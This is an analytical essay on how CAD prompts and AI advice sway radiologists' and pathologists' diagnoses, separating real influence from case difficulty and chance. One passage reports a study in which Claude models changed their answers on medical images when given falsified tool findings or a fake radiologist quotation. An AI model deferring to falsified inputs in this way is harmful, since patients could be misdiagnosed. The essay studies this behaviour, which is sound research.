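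| Readers' miss rate | Tool missed the cancer | Tool marked it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With prompts | 0.594 | 0.124 | 0.470 |
| Without prompts | 0.571 | 0.140 | 0.431 |
| Difference | 0.023 | −0.016 | 0.039 |

With prompts, t is 0.470 for the trial's cancers as a single class. Without prompts, when the tool could not influence the readers, the gap was already 0.431. Applying the formula to the covariance in the previous section gives the same figure, 0.081 / (0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. So shared difficulty accounts for more than nine tenths of the apparent influence.

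The remaining 0.039 has two parts. Readers did 2.3 points worse with prompts than without on cancers the tool had missed, and 1.6 points better on those it had marked. Neither change is statistically significant alone. Alberdi and colleagues also calculated how much each cancer's difficulty changed with prompts, and the difference between marked and missed cancers was just significant (p = 0.045). Their count of individual readers who changed their decisions gives firmer evidence that the correctness of the prompts mattered. The effects on particular cancers could also be larger than the four-point average.

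Mistaking the gap for influence would badly distort a forecast. Suppose the manufacturer cut the tool's miss rate on the trial's cancers from 25% to 2.5%. With a slope of 0.470, the readers' miss rate would fall from 24.2% to 13.6%. But if only 0.039 of the 0.470 is influence, marking another 22.5% of the cancers would lower the readers' miss rate only to 23.3%. Suppose, more generously, that a correct prompt removes about one in nine misses on the newly marked cancers, as it did on the others, and that wrong or missing prompts no longer do any harm. The rate would then fall to about 22%. Both estimates are rough, but they are far above 13.6%.

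The floor has the same problem as the slope. Readers missed 12.4% of the cancers that the tool marked, but most of the marked cancers were easy. A perfect tool would also mark the hard ones, and readers would probably miss far more than 12.4% of them.

The same equations describe false alarms on healthy cases, but the result is quite different. With prompts, readers recalled 20.0% of the marked healthy cases and 9.7% of the unmarked ones, a gap of 0.103. Without prompts, the gap was only 0.034. Two thirds of the larger gap therefore appeared only when readers could see the prompts. This was almost entirely because they recalled fewer of the unmarked cases, a statistically significant fall. For both kinds of case, the gap with prompts is a poor measure of influence alone, but comparing it with the gap for unaided readers is informative.

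Shared difficulty still complicates studies of newer systems. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists examined the same cases with and without an AI system, four weeks apart. In about 120 readings where the AI's diagnosis was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it 93 times. These matches may not all reflect deference, because in 81 of them the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In only 12 had a correct diagnosis become incorrect. In some of the 81, the pathologist may have made a different wrong diagnosis without the AI, in which case the AI influenced the diagnosis without affecting the score.

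One way to remove shared difficulty is to count only the cases that a person first got right alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reports a 7% rate of automation bias, in which pathologists overturned their own correct independent assessments after wrong AI advice. But people who judge the same case twice change some of their answers even without advice. To know how much of the 7% is due to the AI, researchers would need a comparison group that judged the cases twice without advice.

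### No prompt is different from no tool

Even if t(x) measured only influence, it would not show how much a tool helps compared with having no tool, because it compares two situations in which a tool is present. Strigini and colleagues give the example of readers who come to mistrust the tool and disregard it completely. In that case t(x) is zero for every class, but the readers may still perform worse than they would alone, because the tool distracts them.

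With a(x) for the miss rate of the unaided reader, t(x) divides into two parts:

t(x) = [w(x) − a(x)] + [a(x) − g(x)]

The left bracket is the harm done by the tool's failures, and the right bracket is the help from its successes. A t(x) of 0.3 could come entirely from harm or entirely from help, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would want to know which.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave the same when an AI withholds its advice as when they have no AI. They gave 259 American clinicians descriptions of real patients with severe breathing trouble and asked them to decide which of three possible causes to treat. Each clinician first judged three patients without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or a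 version that withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model was deferring to them.

On the decisions where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians whose predictions were withheld left significantly more conditions untreated than they had without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a withheld prediction meant they should judge for themselves. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may have contributed. Still, the result supports the distinction that Strigini and colleagues drew. A reader who sees a mammogram with no prompts is probably not in the same position as a reader without a tool.

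### Showing the same case with right and wrong advice

To isolate the influence of the advice, an experimenter can prepare two versions of the same case, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice, and randomly assign each reader to one version. Each reader should see only one, since they might remember the other. The images are identical, so the case is equally difficult in both versions, and random assignment balances the skill of the readers. The difference between the two miss rates is then t(x). A third version with no advice would separate the harm of incorrect advice from the benefit of correct advice.

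No CAD tool can supply both versions, so experimenters have to fabricate at least one of them. Real tools fail mostly on hard cases, so fabricated errors on obvious cancers may make readers suspicious of the tool. Such errors also give estimates of t(x) for classes where a real tool seldom fails. The model weights t(x) by p(x) × b(x), so a large effect in a class where b(x) is almost zero hardly changes the overall miss rate.

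*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used this design in breast imaging. The researchers had a language model write 15 fictional imaging reports, five each for benign, intermediate and malignant cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each report had two versions, one with an appropriate AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) to one of two survey forms. Each form included every case once, and the two forms had different versions of each case.

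Residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to routine screening. Subtracting their error rate with the right estimate from their error rate with the wrong one gives a value of t(x) for each class of case:

| Class of case | Early-stage residents | Advanced residents |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Intermediate | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Malignant | 0.44 | −0.08 |

Early-stage residents chose correctly for 92% of malignant cases when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. This difference of 0.44 is the only statistically significant one. Advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did slightly better on malignant cases when the estimate was wrong, probably by chance. The 0.44 is close to the 0.470 from the British trial, but it measures the effect of the advice, whereas the 0.470 mostly reflects some cancers being harder to detect.

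The experiment was small, with each cell of the table comparing 25 decisions with 25 others. The residents read descriptions instead of images, and the "correct" answers were two radiologists' judgements about fictional patients. Half the advice was wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, and advanced residents noticed. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 in the correct estimates and 1 in the wrong ones. Atman and colleagues did not include a condition without advice, so they could not tell how much the wrong advice harmed decisions and how much the correct advice helped.

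A trial with qualified physicians found an effect in the same direction. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. They were randomly assigned to either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians assigned to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint that seems to describe the same trial, reports that it took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the difference between the two groups probably understates the effect on those who did.

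Researchers cannot show one person both versions of a case, because the person would remember the first, but they can show both to an AI model by starting a new session each time. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a test of four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. The models could call on an image-analysis tool, which returned the correct finding in one condition and its opposite in the other. The model the vendor ranks lowest gave the same answer in both conditions for 4 of 20 questions, and the highest-ranked did so for 16 of 18. With difficulty held constant, the tool had a large influence on the lowest-ranked model's answers to these questions and little on the highest-ranked model's.

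Influence also depended on how the advice was presented. When Roy and colleagues presented the same false finding as a quotation from a radiologist, the highest-ranked model changed 10 of its 13 correct answers, compared with 1 of 13 when the finding came from the tool. They caution that the quotation differed from the tool's output in several ways besides its supposed source, and that they ran 20 of a planned 251 cases. If people respond similarly, a measured t(x) applies only to the form of presentation used in the experiment.

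Experiments with real mammograms have so far been less able to separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the case. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced ones rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Difficulty alone could hardly explain such large gaps. But unless other readers saw the same 12 mammograms with correct suggestions, some of the difference may be because those 12 were harder to rate.

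Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided that problem by having the same ten NHS readers judge the same 60 mammograms twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. This 32-point fall is the harm bracket of t(x), and it is more than ten times the 2.3 points in the British trial.

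However, all ten readers did the two rounds in the same order, which may have affected the results. On healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas it would have fallen if readers had followed the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* quotes the researchers' explanation that readers may dismiss false prompts. But sensitivity and specificity would also have changed in these directions if the readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. A comparison group that read the mammograms twice without AI would have shown how much of the fall in sensitivity came from the AI.

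## Decisions that prompts helped and decisions they hurt

Readers in the British trial missed cancers 741 times without prompts and 724 times with them. The small difference could mean that prompts changed few decisions, or that they corrected a few hundred misses and caused nearly as many. Because each reader judged each cancer under both conditions, Alberdi and colleagues could tell which by counting the decisions that changed.

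### Counting the changes

They set aside every pair of decisions in which a reader was right both times or wrong both times. That left 422 of the 2,988 complete pairs for cancers, or about one in seven. They also counted the changes on healthy cases. The next table gives the counts and the net effect, calculated by subtraction.

| Cases | Worse with prompts | Better with prompts | Net effect of prompts |
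|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool missed | 89 | 73 | 16 more errors |
| Cancers the tool marked | 113 | 147 | 34 fewer errors |
| Healthy cases the tool marked | 495 | 443 | 52 more errors |
| Healthy cases the tool left unmarked | 42 | 103 | 61 fewer errors |

Some of these changes would have happened without any prompts, and such chance changes should go equally often in both directions. If a reader recalls a particular cancer with probability p at each reading, the chance of recalling it only with prompts is p × (1 − p), the same as the chance of recalling it only without them, whether the cancer is easy or hard to detect.

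On cancers the tool had missed, 89 of the changed decisions were worse and 73 were better, so the odds of a change being worse were 1.22. On cancers it had marked, 113 were worse and 147 were better, for odds of 0.77. The first odds are 1.58 times the second, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables of counts, gives a p-value of 0.027. For healthy cases the ratio was 2.74, with a p-value of about one in ten million.

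The tool's output had sorted the cases before any reader saw them, so a reader's performance could not affect which row a case fell in. The p-value for cancers is probably too small, though. Fisher's test treats each changed decision as independent, but 162 of them concern only 15 cancers, and an oddity in one image could sway many readers. The cancer-by-cancer comparison avoids this problem but only just reached significance. The same comparison for healthy cases gave p = 0.003. The evidence that correct and incorrect prompts pushed readers in different directions is therefore strong for false alarms and modest for misses.

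The table doesn't show how many decisions the prompts changed. If chance changes cancel out, prompts caused at least the net shifts on cancers, 16 in one direction and 34 in the other. The remaining 372 changes could all be due to chance, or they could include many more decisions that prompts helped and hurt in equal numbers. The trial did not include a second reading without prompts, which would have shown how often readers change their minds anyway.

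### Recalling the woman without finding the cancer

A reader can also recall a woman who has cancer because of something harmless elsewhere on the image, and this is counted as a success in the trial's totals. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper forms to see which features readers had marked. They copied the prompts and an expert radiologist's outline of each cancer onto a transparent sheet, laid it over each reader's form, and recorded which marks coincided. The resulting database contains 2,889 readings of 59 cancers.

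The main analyses covered the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. About 13.5% of the recalls were based on a feature that was not the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, although only 78 involved the same reader and the same cancer both times. Prompts therefore did not inflate the trial's sensitivity figures by adding recalls of this kind, but some of the "better" and "worse" decisions in the table above do not reflect whether the reader saw the tumour.

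The cancellation is easier to see in individual features. The expert had identified 82 cancerous features in these 45 cases, and the tool had correctly prompted 48 of them. Readers who could see the prompts were 2.0 percentage points more likely to judge these 48 features suspicious, but 3.7 points less likely to judge the other 34 suspicious. The average change, weighted by the number of features, is −0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

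The loss is better established than the gain. Alberdi and colleagues reported one-sided confidence bounds, which test for an effect in only one direction, and the bound for the gain is just 0.01 points above zero. A conventional two-sided interval would include zero for the gain, but probably not for the loss. Prompts on harmless features also made readers 4.9 points more likely to judge those features suspicious, compared with 2.8 points for prompts on cancers.

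### Easy cancers, hard cancers and skilled readers

In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues also asked whether the effect of prompts depended on how hard a cancer was to detect. They fitted a curve to the change in each cancer's difficulty with prompts, which showed that cancers missed by fewer than about 60% of unaided readers tended to become easier, and those missed by more tended to become harder. Only 11 of the 60 cancers were above that threshold, and the tool had missed most of the hard ones, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a cancer's difficulty from the effect of a missing prompt.

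Povyakalo and colleagues extended this analysis in 2013 to include the reader's skill. They described each decision about a cancer by the cancer's difficulty d and the reader's ability s, both taken from the unprompted readings. Ability is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a reader who recalls healthy women as readily as women with cancer scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, with an average of 0.57. Healthy cases affect the analysis only through the specificity term in s.

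Povyakalo and colleagues then used logistic regression to estimate the probability that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d. Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1. They fitted separate models to the unprompted and prompted decisions. Each model could include the logarithms of d and s, the squares and cubes of these logarithms, and products of the two.

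To decide which terms to keep, they began with a constant and let a stepwise procedure add the most informative term, drop any that had stopped being useful, and repeat. It stopped when no change could lower the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = deviance + 2 × number of parameters + a constant

Deviance measures how badly the model fits, so a new term has to lower it by more than its penalty of 2. Both final models kept terms that multiply difficulty by ability, which means a cancer's difficulty affects some readers more than others.

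The estimated effect of the prompts is the difference between the two models:

impact(d, s) = P(recall with prompts) − P(recall without prompts)

As a check, Povyakalo and colleagues also modelled the changed decisions directly. Decisions that were right both times add equally to both probabilities and cancel out, so the impact should equal the probability that a decision was aided minus the probability that it was hindered. The two methods produced the same pattern.

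The effect of prompts varied with the reader's ability (s) and the cancer's difficulty (d). Prompts helped most when a slightly below-average reader (s = 0.51) examined a cancer of moderate difficulty (d = 0.28), raising the chance of recall from 0.66 to 0.75. They hurt most when a reader with s = 0.758 examined a cancer that half the readers missed, lowering the chance of recall from 0.74 to 0.51.

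To check the map against the raw data, they divided the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. The 44 less able readers improved by 0.016 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028) on the 45 easier cancers, and the six most able readers got worse by 0.145 (0.034 to 0.257) on the 15 harder cancers.

The harm per decision looks nine times as large as the benefit, but it applies to far fewer decisions. The 44 readers made 1,977 decisions about the easier cancers and gained about 32 correct ones, with an interval of roughly 6 to 55. The six readers made 89 decisions about the harder cancers and lost about 13 correct ones, with an interval of 3 to 23. Together these give a net gain of 19, compared with 17 for the whole trial, so the remaining 930 or so decisions contributed a net loss of about two. Those include all the decisions of the 44 ordinary readers on the hard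 cancers, where a second look would have been most valuable.

Povyakalo and colleagues concluded that the trial found no overall effect because systematic benefits and harms cancelled out, but the harms aren't needed to explain the result. If the prompts had not hurt the six readers, they would have prevented about 30 misses instead of 17, raising sensitivity by only one percentage point. The trial's confidence intervals for sensitivity were four points wide, so it would probably still have reported no significant difference.

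### Cut-offs chosen after looking

Povyakalo and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory and acknowledged choosing the cut-offs after seeing the map. They wrote that a line at 0.65 looked like a good "ad hoc" separator between readers whom the tool had hindered and readers whom it had helped. Testing that division on the data that suggested it can confirm that the map describes those data, but not that another 50 readers would divide in the same place. The confidence intervals also don't account for the search for cut-offs. The cut-off for difficulty had also changed, from 0.6 in the earlier analysis to 0.5.

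All of the reported harm comes from six people. On the map, the point of greatest harm lies at the best reader's score, at the edge of the data, where fitted curves are least reliable. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted the models to the 45 cancers the tool had correctly marked, the estimated harm at that score grew to 0.43, with the chance of recall falling from 0.71 to 0.28. Correct prompts are unlikely to have made the best reader in the trial miss most of the cancers he or she would otherwise have recalled. The large estimate is more likely the result of a curve bending too sharply through sparse data.

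The trial's own team reported "no evidence" that the tool affected able and less able readers differently, in a passage that Povyakalo and colleagues quote. Both findings can be true. Thirteen lost decisions are 14.5% of the six readers' decisions on hard cancers but only 3.6% of their decisions on all 60, and a comparison based on so few readers would easily miss a change of that size. But the harm is therefore visible only after dividing the cancers at a point chosen from the results.

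### How luck can imitate harm

A more specific worry is that Povyakalo and colleagues identified the six "most able" readers by their unprompted scores, then measured the change from those same unprompted readings to the prompted ones. A score from one reading session reflects both skill and luck. The top-ranked readers are more likely than others to have been lucky, so their scores will tend to drop on a second reading even if nothing else has changed. This effect, called regression to the mean, would by itself make prompts appear to harm the best readers.

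Selecting hard cancers has the opposite effect. Some cancers look hard partly because more readers than usual happened to miss them, and these should look easier on rereading. For the six best readers on the 15 hardest cancers, the two distortions act in opposite directions but are unlikely to be equally strong. Fifty readers judged each cancer, so the estimate of its difficulty is quite precise, and the artificial improvement should be only a point or two.

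Luck could explain at most 9.8 points of the observed 14.5-point drop, or about nine of the 13 lost decisions. Without prompts, the six readers recalled 40.4% of the hard cancers, compared with 30.6% for all 50 readers, so they would have fallen back to 30.6% if their whole advantage had been luck. In that case, the data would be compatible with no harm at all, because the confidence interval for the drop starts at 3.4 points, below the 9.8 that luck would explain.

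Some of their advantage was surely real, and the changed decisions allow a rough estimate of how much. If a reader recalls a case with probability p each time, two readings disagree with probability 2 × p × (1 − p), which is twice the chance variance of a single reading. Readers changed 14.1% of their decisions on cancers and 18.1% on healthy cases. The variance that luck adds to a reader's ability score is then about:

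0.141 / (2 × 60) + 0.181 / (2 × 120) ≈ 0.0019

The variance of the 50 scores, read from the published histogram, is about 0.0055, so luck accounts for roughly a third of the differences between readers. That share is probably a slight overestimate, because prompts caused some of the changes.

The six best readers averaged about 0.70, 0.13 above the mean. On a second reading without any software, they should lose about a third of that lead, or 0.045. Around three fifths of the drop would come from sensitivity, or about ten decisions across six readers and 60 cancers. Luck matters most on cancers that a reader sometimes recalls and sometimes misses, so perhaps half of the ten would fall among the 15 hard ones. Luck would then explain about five of the 13 lost decisions. The other eight would still need an explanation, but eight decisions by six people are weak evidence.

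Povyakalo and colleagues replied briefly that they did not believe regression to the mean had much influence on the results, because the correlation between readers' ability and their unprompted sensitivity was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). This reply has some merit, because if ability scores mostly reflected specificity, choosing readers by ability would not pick out those who had detected more cancers by luck.

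But a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is weak evidence that a correlation is absent. Sensitivity is also part of the ability score, so a lucky run on the cancers raises both by the same amount. Readers who recall freely tend to have high sensitivity and low specificity, and this trade-off can hide the link between the score and sensitivity without removing the effect of luck. The six readers recalled more of the hard cancers than the other readers did. The reply reduces the worry a little but does not remove it.

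The 2008 analysis handles the problem better. Alberdi and colleagues calculated each reader's ability, and the difficulty of each feature, from the prompted and unprompted readings together. Call a reader's unprompted score u and the prompted score v. The relation between the sum used for ranking and the change being measured is:

cov(u + v, v − u) = var(v) − var(u)

If luck varies equally in both sessions, its contributions to the right-hand side cancel. A lucky unprompted session then no longer both puts a reader among the best and guarantees an apparent decline.

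Even with this correction, the most effective 10% to 20% of readers were significantly less likely to judge moderately difficult cancer features suspicious when a correct prompt was present. This is the best evidence that the tool hindered skilled readers, but it comes from the same 50 people as the 2013 result. The 2008 map also shows significant harm on the easiest features, whereas the 2013 analysis found that prompts helped with easy cancers.

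The crossover at a difficulty of 0.6 holds up better under this examination. Luck would make hard cancers look easier on rereading and easy cancers look harder, but Alberdi and colleagues found the reverse.

### The same test with 140 radiologists

A much larger experiment with chest X-rays shows how strong the illusion can be. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed the work of 140 radiologists on 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture, with and without an AI system's estimates. A radiologist's error was the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, between their estimate and the average estimate of five chest specialists. The effect of the AI is the error without it minus the error with it, so a positive number means the AI helped.

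Yu and colleagues tested whether radiologists who do worse alone gain more from AI. Their derivation shows why the obvious method fails. Let u* be a radiologist's true error without AI, a* the true error with it, and e the part of the measured unaided error that is due to chance. Anyone who plots the measured benefit against the measured unaided error will find a line with this slope:

slope = [cov(u* − a*, u*) + var(e)] / [var(u*) + var(e)]

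If the AI helps everyone equally, the covariance is zero, but the slope is still positive and equals the share of the variance in the scores that is due to luck. In the British trial, that share was about a third, by the estimate above.

Their solution, split sampling, measures a radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another, so luck on the first set doesn't affect the results on the second. The table below compares the two methods, with radiologists' readings grouped into five bands by unaided error.

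| Error without AI | AI's effect, same cases used for skill | AI's effect, separate cases used for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.15 | −0.25 |
| Second lowest | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Middle | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Second highest | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Highest | 0.41 | −0.42 |

When the same cases are used for both purposes, the AI seems to clearly harm the best radiologists (95% confidence interval −1.47 to −0.84) and help weaker ones, the pattern Povyakalo and colleagues reported for mammograms. With separate cases, nearly four fifths of the apparent harm disappears, and the confidence interval for the rest includes zero (−0.70 to 0.21). The overall slope was 0.31 and highly significant with the naive method, but not significantly different from zero with split sampling.

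The result doesn't prove that prompts did no harm to the six mammogram readers. The task, the software and the measure of error were all different, and even with 140 radiologists the interval is consistent with a small effect. But if a method produces the pattern by chance alone in one experiment, finding the pattern with that method in another cannot be good evidence that it is real. With the British data, an analyst could use split sampling, ranking the readers on half of the cancers and measuring the effect of prompts on the other half, although with 60 cancers the estimate would be imprecise.

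### Do some people benefit more than others?

Yu and colleagues found that AI's effect differed between radiologists, from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4, after a statistical correction that pulls noisier results further toward the group average. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* quotes one of the senior researchers as saying that "some are helped while others are hurt by it". However, the effect varied much less than the radiologists' skill. The middle half of the radiologists fell within a band of 0.8 points, while their error without AI ran from about 6 to 14. Those who did well alone also tended to do well with AI.

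Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict, separately or in combination, which radiologists would gain.

Reviews of other kinds of imaging often report that less experienced readers gain more. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found that trainees, junior doctors and emergency physicians generally improved more than specialists. Regression to the mean can't produce this difference, because a doctor's job title doesn't depend on performance in the experiment. Yu and colleagues' results may differ because they studied only radiologists, whereas the fracture studies also included people who do not read X-rays for a living, and someone who misses many fractures has more room to improve.

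The evidence on cancer is more limited. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* compared experience levels in 13 studies, and several showed larger gains for less experienced readers. But many had only one reader at a given level, so a difference between levels might be a difference between two individuals. For nodules on lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports that sensitivity rose 17.4 points for junior readers and 11 points for senior ones. The senior figure comes from a single study and the studies define "junior" differently, so the review warns against treating the gap as evidence that juniors benefit more.

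Differences between cases are easier to demonstrate. Yu and colleagues found that the AI's accuracy on a case mattered far more than any trait of the radiologist. When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the specialists', radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 16.8, though this happened in only 371 of more than 176,000 estimates in the two groups. The researchers warn that they did not set the AI's estimates artificially, so the cases it got badly wrong may differ in other ways. AI accuracy also mattered in an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), where AI suggestions changed how readers searched the images only when the suggestions were false.

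Because no known trait identifies the radiologists who will gain from the AI, Yu and colleagues suggest testing each one on cases like those in the clinic before deciding who should have it. This would be hard to do in breast screening. Readers in the British trial changed about 14% of their decisions on cancers between one reading and the next, so detecting a change of five percentage points in one reader's sensitivity would take about 215 cancers, each read twice. A reader who examines 5,000 screening cases a year sees that many cancers in a little under five years.

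## What readers infer from a missing or wrong prompt

With prompts, readers in the British trial recalled fewer of the healthy women whose images the tool had left blank, and they missed slightly more of the cancers it had failed to mark. Both changes would follow if readers took a missing prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The manufacturer warned users on the device's label not to drop a suspicious finding just because the tool had not marked it, according to the handbook chapter *Computer Aided Detection* by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues.

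The trial gave researchers few chances to study such inferences, because the tool missed 15 cancers and only three to six of those had no prompts anywhere on the images. Alberdi and colleagues therefore ran two follow-up studies, published in 2004, on mammograms chosen so that the tool would fail often.

### Two groups of readers

The manufacturer supplied 60 cases from the collection it had used to train its algorithms. Thirty were cancers. The tool had marked 10 of these correctly, marked 11 wrongly and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read each case once, with prompts, in Study 1. Alberdi and colleagues did not tell them how badly the tool would perform, and disguised its poorer performance by keeping the number of correctly marked cancers close to the number in each batch of the trial.

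The disguise seems to have worked. Ten of the 20 returned the final questionnaire, and four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, although it had missed two thirds rather than a quarter. Five found the prompts more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting. A reader notices that the tool has missed a cancer only if he or she finds it anyway, so readers don't notice the most important misses, the cancers that both they and the tool miss.

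The 20 readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, either because the tool's failures had misled them or because the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out which, Alberdi and colleagues recruited 19 other readers for Study 2 to read the same cases without prompts. These readers recalled 68% of the cancers.

Six of the most senior readers in Study 2 then looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. For five cancers, at least two of these readers could see nothing even with a magnifying glass. Alberdi and colleagues set aside six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. On the other 24, sensitivity was 61% with prompts and 73% without, still a statistically significant difference.

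Excluding the six probably weakened the case against the tool. Four were unmarked cancers, and the published percentages imply that readers without the tool recalled these four about 36% of the time, three times their rate for healthy cases, while readers using it recalled them about 6% of the time. Perhaps some of the cancers were visible after all. Or perhaps readers without the tool recalled the women because the films were poor, as the senior readers judged most of them to be, and readers with a blank printout felt less need to recall them.

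The next table gives the recall rates for the remaining cases. The last two columns are calculated from them. The odds of recall are the share of cases recalled divided by the share not recalled.

| Cases | Recalled with prompts (Study 1) | Recalled without prompts (Study 2) | Gap in percentage points | Odds with prompts ÷ odds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% | 9 | 0.47 |
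| Cancers, wrongly marked (9) | 55% | 67% | 12 | 0.60 |
| Cancers, unmarked (5) | 33% | 54% | 21 | 0.42 |
| Healthy cases, marked | 8% | 13% | 5 | 0.58 |
| Healthy cases, unmarked | 6% | 12% | 6 | 0.47 |

### Subtracting the difference between the groups

The gap is largest on the unmarked cancers, as expected if readers trust the tool when it marks nothing. But readers with prompts also did nine points worse on the cancers the tool had marked correctly, where prompts should have helped or made no difference.

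The readers in the two studies may simply have differed. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them at random because they designed Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 in Study 2. The readers in Study 2 also marked their findings on an outline drawing of the breasts, while those in Study 1 used a printout of the images.

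If the nine points are a general difference between the groups, subtracting them leaves 12 points of harm on the unmarked cancers and three on the wrongly marked ones. This correction is probably too small, because a reader who is slightly more reluctant to recall will miss few extra obvious cancers but many extra borderline ones. The same reluctance therefore produces a larger gap where sensitivity is 54% than where it is 90%.

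Odds allow for this better than percentage points do. On correctly marked cancers, the odds of recall with prompts were 0.47 times the odds without. Applying the same ratio to the unmarked cancers predicts a sensitivity of 36% for the readers with prompts, close to the actual 33%, so on this measure nearly all of the harm from missing prompts disappears. The ratio lies between 0.42 and 0.60 in every row of the table, including the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked. The readers in Study 1 were less willing to recall anyone, whatever the tool had marked.

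This calculation is rough because it averages over cancers of unequal difficulty and relies on the gap on correctly marked cancers, which is not statistically significant. It also doesn't rule out an effect of the tool, which might have made the whole group more reluctant. The trial's records could help to decide between these explanations. All 20 readers in Study 1 and 11 of those in Study 2 had read the trial's 180 cases without prompts, so an analyst could check whether the Study 1 readers were already more reluctant than the Study 2 readers.

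The same difficulty affects the loss of sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found with a modern AI system.

### The same radiologists on marked and unmarked cancers

In an American study from the same period, 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms with and without CAD software, in sessions six months apart, so the comparison does not depend on matching two groups. Stephen Taplin and colleagues published the study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2006, and Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* summarises it. Of the women, 114 had developed cancer within a year of the mammogram, 113 in the following year, and 114 had remained free of it.

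For cancers diagnosed within a year, overall sensitivity was 63.2% without the software and 62% with it. Sensitivity rose from 82.7% to 83.1% on the cancers the software had marked and fell from 37.4% to 30.1% on the unmarked ones. The later cancers followed a similar pattern, and in both sets the difference between marked and unmarked cancers was statistically significant.

A general reluctance cannot explain the loss here. If the radiologists had become reluctant enough to lose seven points on the unmarked cancers, the same change in odds would have cut their sensitivity on the marked ones to about 77%, but it stayed at 83%. This is better evidence than Studies 1 and 2 that a missing mark makes readers miss cancers. It also suggests a smaller loss, about a third of the 21 points in the table above, though still three times the 2.3 points in the British trial.

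In Medical Xpress' *Technology can't replace doctors' judgment in reading mammograms* (2006), Taplin said the result showed "it is hard to ignore the technology", and that the technology's originators say radiologists should not defer to it in this way. Alberdi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who showed seven radiologists digitised mammograms without prompts and with four sets of prompts of varying accuracy. As the prompts became less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in the unprompted areas. Because the experimenters controlled the prompts, the tool's tendency to fail on hard cancers explains less of this result.

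### What the marks on paper show

All these studies except Zheng's count recalls of women with cancer, including lucky ones in which the reader was worried about a harmless spot. In the British trial, readers who recalled a woman for the wrong spot in one condition did so again in the other condition about 40% of the time, found the cancer 25% of the time and did not recall her 35% of the time. A tool that put no prompts on an image might therefore lower sensitivity merely by removing some lucky recalls.

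Alberdi and colleagues' 2008 lesion-by-lesion analysis addresses this because it records how readers marked and scored the tumour itself. They distinguished between marking a feature at all and giving it a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5, which would normally lead to a recall. The next table compares the effects of prompts on suspicion, from the previous section, with their effects on marking, in percentage points.

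| Feature | Change in how often readers marked it | Change in how often they judged it suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly prompted | +1.6 | +2.0 |
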